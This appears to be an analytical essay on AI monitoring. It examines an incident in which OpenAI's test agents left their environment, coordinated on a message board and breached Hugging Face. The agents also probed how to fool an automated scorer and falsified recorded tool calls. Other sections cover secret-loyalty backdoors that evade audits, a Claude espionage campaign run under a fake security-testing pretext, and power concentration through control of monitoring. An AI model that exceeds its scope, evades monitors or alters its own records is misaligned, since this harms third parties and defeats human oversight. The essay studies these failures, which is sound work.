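The table probably makes detection look better than it is, since undiscovered incidents have no lag to record. In *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The law may not help much, because European reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

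### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If this is right, the main lesson of the incident is about coverage, because OpenAI already had a tool that worked but hadn't switched it on where it was needed.

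There is good evidence that a monitor could have paged someone more than a day before the breach, which began early on 11 July. By early on 10 July, agents had been on the internet for two days and dozens of them were trading messages. They also wrote about it openly. One reasoned, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." That came too late to count as early warning, but on 8 July agents had written just as openly about discovering the message board. Even a simple monitor could flag text like this.

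OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, on records of the incident. The experiments were preliminary, but the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. Unlike a page to staff, this kind of check can block an action without waiting for a person to respond.

But all this evidence is retrospective. When OpenAI reviewed its old records, it deliberately improved its monitors' recall for the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. OpenAI does not say how much the system now in use benefited from this. If it did, the system was tested on behaviour it had been improved to detect, so its catching the July agents tells us little about whether it would catch a new kind of incident.

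Anyone who opens the right transcript today can see the problem, but in July somebody would have had to pick it out from everything else OpenAI's models were doing. The company's own review covered millions of runs. OpenAI has not published how many false alarms its current monitor sends to staff, so we can't tell whether they would have taken an alert about this run seriously.

This objection is weaker than it looks for the July tests alone. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them, or a few in every hundred, ended up on the message board. A single alert would have been enough if staff had believed it. The objection is stronger against a monitor that covers all of OpenAI's work with tools, because such events are much rarer there.

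More seriously, OpenAI claims only that the monitor would have *paged* its staff. On 27 June a tool did alert them, they found the right cause, and the run continued. On 5 July they found a complete takeover, and they restarted the tests two days later. They might have responded to a third alert the same way unless it contained new information. A chain-of-thought monitor could well have provided that. Reasoning that shows the agents know they are out of bounds and are continuing anyway is harder to dismiss as part of the test than a port sweep, which shows that something is probing the network.

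So the claim is credible about detection, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have prevented the attack. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim. METR and Redwood's investigation did not extend to checking OpenAI's account, and they did not see the company's report before it came out.

It is also unclear how long the evidence for the claim will stay relevant. It depends on the frank written reasoning of the models OpenAI was running in July, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had far more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

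### What METR and Redwood found

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days in all, under terms that let it redact non-public information. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags they needed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated to get a flag. Much of what they did next was aimed at learning how this scorer worked and how to fool it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening.

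The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ordinary cheating over three days, so there was no plan against Hugging Face for a monitor to find at the start. On 8 July a reviewer would have seen agents asking each other for help with impossible tasks, which looks like a nuisance. By the afternoon of 11 July about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned the attack. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, though they often acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of scope. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

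A monitor that reads one trajectory at a time could miss part of this, because the agents divided up the work. One searched for logins, another tested them and a third coordinated. OpenAI had already concluded from the speedrun incident that it needed to judge whole sequences of actions, and here the relevant sequence ran across hundreds of agents.

#### Tampering with the record

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed a clear interest in altering the record of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command differed from the one the machine had run. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases, which would by design be harder to find.

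OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the finding that agents had altered some of the transcripts OpenAI handed over. Perhaps the monitors read a different log, or perhaps the two reports cover different attempts. The answer matters because a monitor that sees only actions is useless if the agent can edit the record of them.

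The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, so models never learn to adjust it for a grader. If so, that is a benefit of the policy and another reason to give a monitor the reasoning as well as the actions.

#### AI agents as investigators

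The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was more than they could read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The results were often poor. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An automated search for falsified tool calls missed several, including some by the agent that had founded the message board. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which Wijk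 and colleagues cite, had already found that agents' judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human experts.

They also had to consider that their AI readers might lie to them. One of those readers, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models in the attack, and reading about agents that colluded might have made it more inclined to collude. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed them.

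The investigators missed things even though they already knew when the attack had happened and who had been attacked, which is fairly strong support for the worry about finding one alert among millions. OpenAI had also picked out most of the transcripts for them with a simple text search, which was possible only because somebody by then knew the name of the place where the agents had posted.

GPT-5.6 Sol may still be a decent live monitor, even if it is bad at reconstructing incidents afterward. The investigators were trying to work out who did what, and why, across a thousand interlocking stories. A monitor has the much easier job of noticing that one agent is somewhere it shouldn't be.

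### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new rules respond quite closely to the failures in the timeline. To address the gap in coverage, OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of Astra's class, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools at all. These rules would have covered the July tests. They leave out weaker models, which is reasonable as long as OpenAI correctly judges which models are weak.

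The company has also set the time limits described in the previous section. An alert must go out within 30 minutes, and staff then have another 30 to show that it is false or pause the activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour.

Under such a rule, if staff had treated the 12:03 alert on 19 July as severe, they would have had to pause the activity by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But they would have needed to know what to pause, and OpenAI only later traced the alert to ExploitGym.

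The rule would have helped less on 27 June, because it forces a pause when people are uncertain, and the on-call staff that day do not seem to have been. They had an explanation and saw no reason to stop. OpenAI also plans a list of behaviours that responders must escalate whatever they think of them, which might have changed the staff's decision. The list is to include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Under it, staff would have had to escalate the discovery of the message board.

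OpenAI is also defining who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Approval to restart matters as much as the power to stop, because OpenAI had halted and then resumed the tests that led to the attack. A repeat of 7 July becomes less likely if nobody may restart a run until someone has both fixed the software and explained the agents' behaviour.

Two further measures were unfinished when OpenAI announced them in August. One would end a test automatically if the people paged did not answer within a short time. The other would let responders halt every run of a given kind, or every run using a given type of agent, across the company. The second is needed because even a company with good alerts cannot stop a model quickly if it takes more than a week to find every copy, as OpenAI did after 20 July. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the experimental model's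 family by 23 July, but then found another version still running, which it shut down on 29 July.

OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. The July incident is a good argument for it. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, and after an alert on a Sunday, OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to start stopping the runs. A mistaken shutdown does little harm in a test environment, so this is one of the easier places to automate the decision.

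### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its testing. The state alleges that the company broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about safety, and that its testing was a public nuisance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because the test environment was flawed and proper oversight was lacking.

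California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that the figure of 80 counts cases OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. "Lost control" could cover anything from a blocked attempt to reach a website to the Hugging Face breach. One of the more serious allegations in the complaint is that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

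The figure is also ambiguous as evidence about monitoring, because a company that did no monitoring would have had no escapes to report. It could mean that OpenAI's agents escape often or that the company has become good at finding escapes, and probably both are partly true. The figure would be more informative alongside the total number of test runs, how long each escape took to detect, and whether OpenAI's own monitors or someone else found it.

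The state's better argument is Bonta's allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI's own timeline gives this some support, particularly the entries for late May and 27 June. Whether it amounts to deception is a legal question that depends on what OpenAI was promising at the time. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

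OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying and disclosing such behaviour. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay a $2,500 penalty for each violation proven at trial. Proving each violation would require details of individual incidents, which the figure of 80 does not include.

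## How control of monitoring becomes power

California will probably have to build much of its case on records that OpenAI's own staff keep. Anyone who depends on a monitored AI system can end up in the same position, because whoever controls the monitoring also holds most of the evidence about what happened.

A ministry that pays housing and disability benefits hires a company whose AI agents read the applications, check the documents, write to claimants about missing papers and decide the simpler cases. The agents handle 8,000 claims per working day. They run on the company's computers, and ten of its engineers operate the monitor. These engineers can read every trajectory, write the rules for alerts, close an alert or pass it on, and pause the agents. The minister remains legally responsible for every decision.

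### What the ten engineers can do

First, the engineers can see information that others can't. One claimant's trajectory may contain medical letters, bank statements and the reason she left her husband, and an engineer could look up a neighbour or a journalist. What the engineers learn about the ministry may be worth even more to the company. They can see which districts have the most refusals, which officials overrule the agents, and how the ministry has told the agents to treat self-employed people, perhaps months before the minister announces it. They can also see how little work the ministry's staff could still do without the agents, which is useful to the company when the contract comes up for renewal.

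The engineers also decide what counts as a violation. Suppose they set the monitor to flag every claim that an agent approves without a signed lease and send it to the ministry's staff to check. The rule catches 400 claims a day, mostly from people who rent a room informally, but the staff can check only 250. After 100 working days, 15,000 people are waiting for their money, though nobody has refused them or changed the law on benefits. If the engineers write no rule to flag wrongful refusals, the ministry's figures will also make the agents look too generous and never too strict.

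Control of monitoring can become power without anyone intending it, since the engineers may only have wanted to prevent fraud. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes the concentration of power among the systemic risks of AI, which can arise without any single person planning them.

Suppose next that a software update makes the agents misread a medical form, and they wrongly refuse 3,000 people. The monitor raises an alert, and an engineer closes it as noise. The ministry doesn't learn of the fault, and each claimant has only her own letter, which looks like a decision about her alone. The engineer may have acted in good faith, as OpenAI's on-call staff apparently did on 27 June when they let the run continue. Releasing alerts can be as useful to the company as suppressing them. In the week when parliament debates the contract, it could give a newspaper ten true alerts about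 officials who wrongly overruled the agents, and withhold a hundred cases where the officials were right.

Finally, the engineers can stop or redirect the agents. A pause would hold up 8,000 claims a day, and the ministry has let its caseworkers go, so it will hesitate to dispute an invoice even if the company never threatens one. Redirecting the agents, for instance by moving one region's claims to the back of the queue, attracts less attention. If the minister wants the agents stopped because of the 3,000 refusals, she has to ask the engineers.

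The ministry could look for another supplier, but it may have little choice. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article about market power, describes a cloud computing market that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate and a chip market with even fewer important firms. The article argues that freely available models don't solve this problem, because they need the same chips and data centres. So even with a new supplier, the ministry might still depend on one of the same few companies.

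These abilities are much more dangerous together. An engineer who secretly delays a region's claims should trigger an alert, and he stays hidden only if he or a friend can close the alert.

Still, the ten engineers have limited power over the benefit system. They have managers, contracts and colleagues, they can go to prison for some of this, and any of them might talk to the press. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that people who predict catastrophe or permanent disempowerment from concentrated power should explain why the available means of correction would fail. The same question applies to smaller harms. In the ministry, the ordinary means of correction is an appeal. A refused claimant's lawyer will ask what the agent read and why it refused the claim. The engineers control the records that contain the answers, so the appeal can fail even though the claimant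 still has the right to make it.

### Behaving as if someone were watching

Monitoring can also change what people do even when nobody reads the records. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the *panopticon*, around this idea and published the plan in 1791. The cells form a ring around a central tower. An inspector in the tower can see into every cell, but blinds keep the prisoners from seeing whether he is there. They have to behave as though he were watching, so one inspector, or even an empty tower, can keep order among hundreds of people.

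The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the panopticon famous again in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), where he used it as a model for power in modern schools, factories and hospitals. He argued that the prisoner gradually comes to police himself, so it hardly matters who watches from the tower or why.

This carries over to people who use AI systems only if they know about the monitoring, cannot tell when somebody is looking, have something to lose and can act differently. The ministry's officials meet all these conditions. A caseworker who thinks a refusal is unfair can overrule the agent, but the log records the override under her name. If she has heard that somebody counts overrides, she may let doubtful refusals stand, even if no engineer ever opens the log. Claimants have more to lose but may know less about the monitoring. One who does know might leave out that she drinks heavily,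 although it would help to explain her illness.

The argument is weaker for someone using a chatbot at home. Unlike a prisoner who sees the tower all day, a chatbot user sees an empty text box and may never have read the company's rules on keeping conversations. Such a person won't censor himself much, and the company can still read what he wrote. Whoever controls the monitoring therefore has a reason to advertise it if they mainly want obedience, and to keep quiet about it if they mainly want information.

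AI also changes what monitored people are unsure about. Bentham needed the blinds because an inspector can't look into every cell at once. A language model can read every conversation, so a user who knows this is unsure only whether the model will flag his words and a person will then look at them. That may comfort him if he knows and trusts the rules. If he doesn't know them, he may avoid anything that could look suspicious. We would have to measure how many people do this, since we can't learn it from Bentham or Foucault.

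### Bostrom's case for constant surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that people who believe everything they do is "on the record" will become guarded and bland. Yet the paper seriously argues that humanity may one day need something like a worldwide panopticon.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. The physicists who first thought of a chain reaction had no control over that, and Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that it turned out this way.

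His argument has four premises:

- If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities of this destructive kind.
- States can't reliably detect and stop every individual or small group that prepares a serious crime.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

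Bostrom calls the last three together the *semi-anarchic default condition*. If all four premises hold, the devastation of civilisation is extremely likely unless the world leaves that condition. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether a black ball exists, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that none does.

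He argues for surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Censorship fails because somebody else will rediscover the secret. Restricting the materials fails if they are as common as glass, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. That leaves catching them while they are still preparing. But surveillance at home would not stop two states from attacking each other, so he thinks the world would also need strong global governance.

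Bostrom describes a surveillance system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious scenes to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. If the system cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global economic output. It would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might spread within days, so waiting for the danger to appear could mean acting too late. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

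He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone else, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow anybody to try a better way. He calls a surveillance system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", though he thinks technical and institutional safeguards might reduce the danger. His conclusion is only *pro tanto*, meaning that the argument counts in favour of surveillance but doesn't settle whether the world should have it. Critics sometimes miss this. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues against the proposal, and its author conceded the point when a reader raised it.

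In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) objects to the premise about technology. He doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom can accept part of this, since he says the argument is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. But then the case for a very costly and dangerous system depends on a probability nobody knows how to estimate.

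Surveillance might also create some of the danger it is meant to prevent. Harsh policing can radicalise people, which would add to the few willing to destroy everything. States are dangerous too, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and persuade its population.

Another problem is that a monitor searching for rare offenders can flag far more innocent people than dangerous ones, even if it seldom makes mistakes. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. At one in a million, that is about 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everyone else, it would flag eight million innocent people, or a thousand for each dangerous person. Bostrom thinks that after a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would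 probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. If the police imprisoned everyone the system flagged, it could wrongly flag only about one person in ten thousand to stay within that ratio.

The most serious problem, though, is that his argument justifies suppressing only acts that almost everybody condemns, such as destroying a city, while the cameras would record everything. Only the definition of suspicious activity would keep the officers from acting on the rest. Whoever controls that definition could extend it to strikes or unwelcome opinions without installing new cameras, much as the engineers changed who gets benefits without changing the law.

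### Fewer people who can refuse

Bostrom's system still employs officers, who can refuse an order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle to seizing power. Anyone who seizes a state has always needed soldiers to hold the streets, officials to keep the offices running and technicians to keep the power on. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn the public. If AI systems can do this work and obey a few people, those few no longer need the others' cooperation.

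The danger here comes from AI that does what it is told. Even if monitoring worked perfectly, five people could still end up in control. The term "human control" covers that outcome as well as control by an elected parliament.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the military version, in which a dictator builds a totally loyal force of drones and robots that puts down any uprising. The threat could come from a foreign enemy, from people at the companies that build the force, or from leaders in office who want to escape the limits on their power.

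The ministry is a small-scale example of this. Suppose a minister wants to cut off benefits in a district that voted against her. With 300 caseworkers, she would need a large share of them to cooperate, and one call to a reporter could ruin the plan. With the agents, she needs only the ten engineers to cooperate, or perhaps just one if he can both change the agents' instructions and close the alerts.

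The likelihood of a real coup of this kind depends partly on how much of the work AI can do, whether rivals have AI of similar strength, and whether the systems would obey. Handling benefit claims is far easier than holding a capital city against resistance. A few of the agents in the Hugging Face attack refused to take part, so developers might be able to train models to refuse plainly unlawful orders. But most of the agents joined in, and the people who train a model to refuse such orders could also train it to always obey certain people.

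A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup could still lead to a takeover by the AI itself, even if the AI seemed to be obeying the plotters. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and could not easily use other people to control those systems at the same time. If the systems had aims of their own, they would have an excellent opportunity to take power for themselves. The plotters would also have done without the people who might have noticed that something was wrong with the AI.

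### Secret loyalties

An open order to cut off a district leaves a record that somebody may find. Plotters would do better with a model that has a *secret loyalty*, meaning it has been trained to advance the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. With such a loyalty, the ministry's agents might treat doubtful claims a little more generously in one politician's constituency before an election, and each decision could be defensible by itself.

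Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors would notice a secret loyalty in a model. They trained small open models in three sizes to encourage harmful acts in favour of one politician under narrow conditions, and to behave as ordinary assistants otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

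The auditors then tried to find the loyalty from outside, for instance by asking the models directly or by starting an answer for them to finish. These tests found nothing in any of the models, even when the auditors knew what conditions activated the loyalty. Once they knew which politician it served, the best test on any model succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts (17%). An automated auditor that held whole conversations with the models also couldn't reliably tell them from normal ones without knowing the politician.

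Checking the training data worked better. A language model that read samples of the data could pick out the planted examples, though less precisely when Lamerton and Roger mixed them with more ordinary material. The models were far smaller than commercial ones and the loyalty was deliberately narrow, so these rates may not apply to the ministry's agents. A broader loyalty might show up more often. But the experiment suggests that a ministry could question its agents for weeks and find nothing, while someone at the company with access to the training data might find the cause fairly quickly.

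### When monitoring limits power

This is also the best reply to the worry about the ten engineers. If nobody kept records, an engineer could plant a hidden instruction and no one would find it. Monitoring makes this harder because the engineer must fool or recruit whoever reviews the training data, the instructions and the agents' behaviour. Taking the monitoring away from the ten would not help claimants much if it left some other employee free to change the agents unseen.

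So monitoring can raise the number of people whose cooperation a wrongdoer needs, or lower it. It lowers the number if it lets a few people direct work that once required hundreds, and raises it if the readers are independent of those who build and instruct the agents. In the ministry, much depends on the details of each ability:

| Ability | Gives the engineers more power if | Limits power if |
|---|---|---|
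| Seeing what others can't | only they can read the records, and their own changes leave no trace | the records include their own changes, and somebody independent reads them |
| Deciding what counts as a violation | they write the rules alone and keep them secret | the ministry approves the rules, and claimants can challenge the results |
| Suppressing or releasing an alert | one engineer can close an alert for good | a copy goes at once to someone outside the company |
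| Stopping or redirecting the agents | only they can do it, and the ministry has no other way to pay | the ministry can also stop the agents and has staff to continue the payments |

Bentham similarly wanted the public to be free to enter the tower, so that the inspector would also have to behave.

If 200 officials can read all the records of what AI agents did, the engineers lose their monopoly on that information, but 200 more people can look up a neighbour's medical letters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats neither concentrated nor widely shared access as automatically safe, and argues that the outcome depends on accountability, institutional limits and whether people can contest decisions. Independent reviewers can avoid some of this conflict by concentrating on the engineers. A record of who changed the agents' instructions, or who closed which alert, can expose an abuse without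 revealing anyone's illness.

If no one intervenes, most such arrangements will probably give the engineers more power over time. The company builds the monitor, so it starts out with all four abilities, and every limit in the table requires either the company to give something up or the ministry to pay for something it may never use. Caseworkers kept on standby in case the agents stop, for example, are an obvious target for budget cuts.

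## What AI companies gain from monitoring

The large AI companies have much the same power over their users as the ten engineers had over the ministry. They can read what users write, decide what breaks the rules, choose whether to tell the police, and close accounts. They built their monitoring systems largely to catch misuse, and sometimes they do catch it. But the records also give the companies training data, knowledge of what people want from AI, and influence over who may use its strongest abilities.

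### From a private question to a stored record

If a woman asks ChatGPT for advice about her divorce and uploads her bank statements, OpenAI stores the question, the answer and the files. Under the May 2026 version of its *US privacy policy*, OpenAI also collects her name, payment details, internet address, device type and approximate location. If she links her contacts or other online services, OpenAI receives data from those too. On the free and Go plans, which carry advertising, advertisers may also tell OpenAI what she has bought.

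Google's Gemini can collect more data because it also works as a phone assistant. The March 2026 *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists call and message logs, screen contents and the names of smart-home devices among the data Google can collect, though much of this depends on the user's settings. Gemini can also start listening by mistake when a noise resembles "Hey Google".

OpenAI uses software to look for signs of misuse. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. When the software flags something, trained reviewers read it along with the surrounding conversation and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for deeper investigation or ban the user. In most cases of problematic content, OpenAI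 only warns the user or blocks the answer.

A banned user can appeal, but it is hard to argue against a decision without knowing the reasons for it. In *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI says only that it "may" notify people of its reasons.

AI companies also have people read conversations for reasons other than safety. OpenAI lets authorised employees and contractors read them to help users with problems, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It logs every access. Google has people review a subset of Gemini chats to improve its services. It disconnects the chats from the user's account before contractors see them, but a chat can still identify people if the user typed their names. Both companies advise people not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but someone who needs help with a private matter such as a divorce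 can't easily follow that advice.

The companies keep the records for quite different periods:

| Company | Ordinary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | After a ban, possibly longer, with no stated limit | Misuse logs for up to 30 days by default; approved customers can have their content left out |
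| Anthropic | On business plans, up to 30 days after deletion | Up to two years for the text and seven for the classification scores | At least 30 days by default for the strongest models |
| Google | 18 months by default, or 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity | Up to three years for reviewed chats, even if the user deletes the originals | Work and school accounts may have separate terms |

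Anthropic's safety software scores each flagged conversation, and the company can keep the score for up to seven years, as long as five years after the text is deleted. Without the text, nobody can check whether the software was right, but the company still has a record that it judged the user's conversation to be a violation.

Users can also lose control over how their conversations are used once monitoring software flags them. Anthropic lets people opt out of having their chats used for training, but according to a copy of its privacy policy kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, it still uses flagged conversations for safety research and to improve its models' ability to detect harmful content. These are useful because a monitor needs realistic examples. But the software also flags harmless conversations, and Anthropic can use those too, even if the user has opted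 out.

Consumers can't opt out of safety monitoring, but some businesses can limit it considerably. Approved OpenAI customers can get *zero data retention*, which means the company doesn't keep their prompts or the answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a newer system that detects misuse without retaining customers' data. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert, while the customer sees the details. Axios notes that OpenAI designed this for business customers, not for people with ordinary ChatGPT plans.

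Even the bank could lose zero retention, because OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it from a particular customer for particular models after written notice. In one version of the withdrawal, software reviews the stored content and people see it only if the law requires it. In another, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, people may read whatever the classifiers flag.

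Anthropic has put a useful limit on its own reviewers. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which concerns business customers who previously had zero data retention, staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group can do so in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and the company logs every access in a record that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic runs the log itself, but eligible customers can get records of who accessed their data.

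### An espionage campaign on Claude

The best argument for keeping records is a case Anthropic made public in November 2025. In mid-September, it had noticed suspicious activity by accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group was trying to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

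The attackers had told Claude it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Over ten days, the company investigated, banned the accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities.

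Each request could look harmless on its own, because security firms routinely check servers for weaknesses. Anthropic could see that the same accounts were behind all the attacks, while each victim could see only the attack on its own systems. Anthropic cites this kind of pattern as a reason for storing the traffic of its newest models.

The case is weaker as evidence that monitoring prevents harm, since some break-ins had succeeded before Anthropic acted. Security researchers also complained that its report contained too few technical details for others to check it. Anthropic had an interest in making its models look powerful and its monitoring look necessary. That doesn't make its account false, and the company did disclose a failure of its own safeguards. But we can't tell from one success how many similar campaigns it missed.

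### The account OpenAI banned

The espionage group was breaking the law when Anthropic found it. Companies have a much harder decision when a user writes about violence but hasn't yet done anything.

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a young person in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described scenarios of gun violence, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI didn't call them, and later explained in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that it had banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

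On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. She then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

The monitoring worked here, because the software flagged the right account and people read it eight months before the attack. The dispute is about what those people decided. OpenAI had a serious reason for its high threshold for contacting police, which was that police arriving unannounced can be very distressing for a young person and the family, as Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports. Many people write about violence because they are novelists, frightened or briefly angry, and a lower threshold would send police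 to many more of them.

A call to the police might not have prevented the attack either. Officers had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. But the call would have given them new information, and they were in a better position to combine it with what they already knew.

The ban probably achieved little, because the shooter had a second account. OpenAI found that account only after the police had released her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. A company that bans someone it considers dangerous and tells nobody may lose track of that person.

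OpenAI has since changed its policy. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* quotes Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice-president, as writing that if the company discovered the same account today, it would refer it to the police. The rules OpenAI published in April still refer to an "imminent and credible" risk, but a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. This is probably an improvement, but the rules don't include figures on how many people OpenAI refers and how many of them turn out to be dangerous, so outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold is too low.

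They also depend on OpenAI for much of the evidence in this case. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued the company in California in September 2026 for failing to warn the police. The same month, an American journalist revealed some of the conversations. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, writes that the journalist had learned that ChatGPT taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards, and was still trying to get answers from OpenAI. If the journalist is right, the same record is evidence both that the user was dangerous and that OpenAI's product failed, and OpenAI had controlled who could see it.

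### Deleted chats in court

A company that stores conversations can also lose control of them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often the chatbot reproduced Times articles. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted.

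OpenAI tells users that it erases deleted chats within 30 days unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons. That exception came to cover nearly all users at once when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats from the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans. The order didn't apply to the Enterprise and Edu plans or to business customers with zero retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved.

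In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, partly because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, unlike people whose phone calls are secretly recorded. A protective order limited who could see the material and how they could use it.

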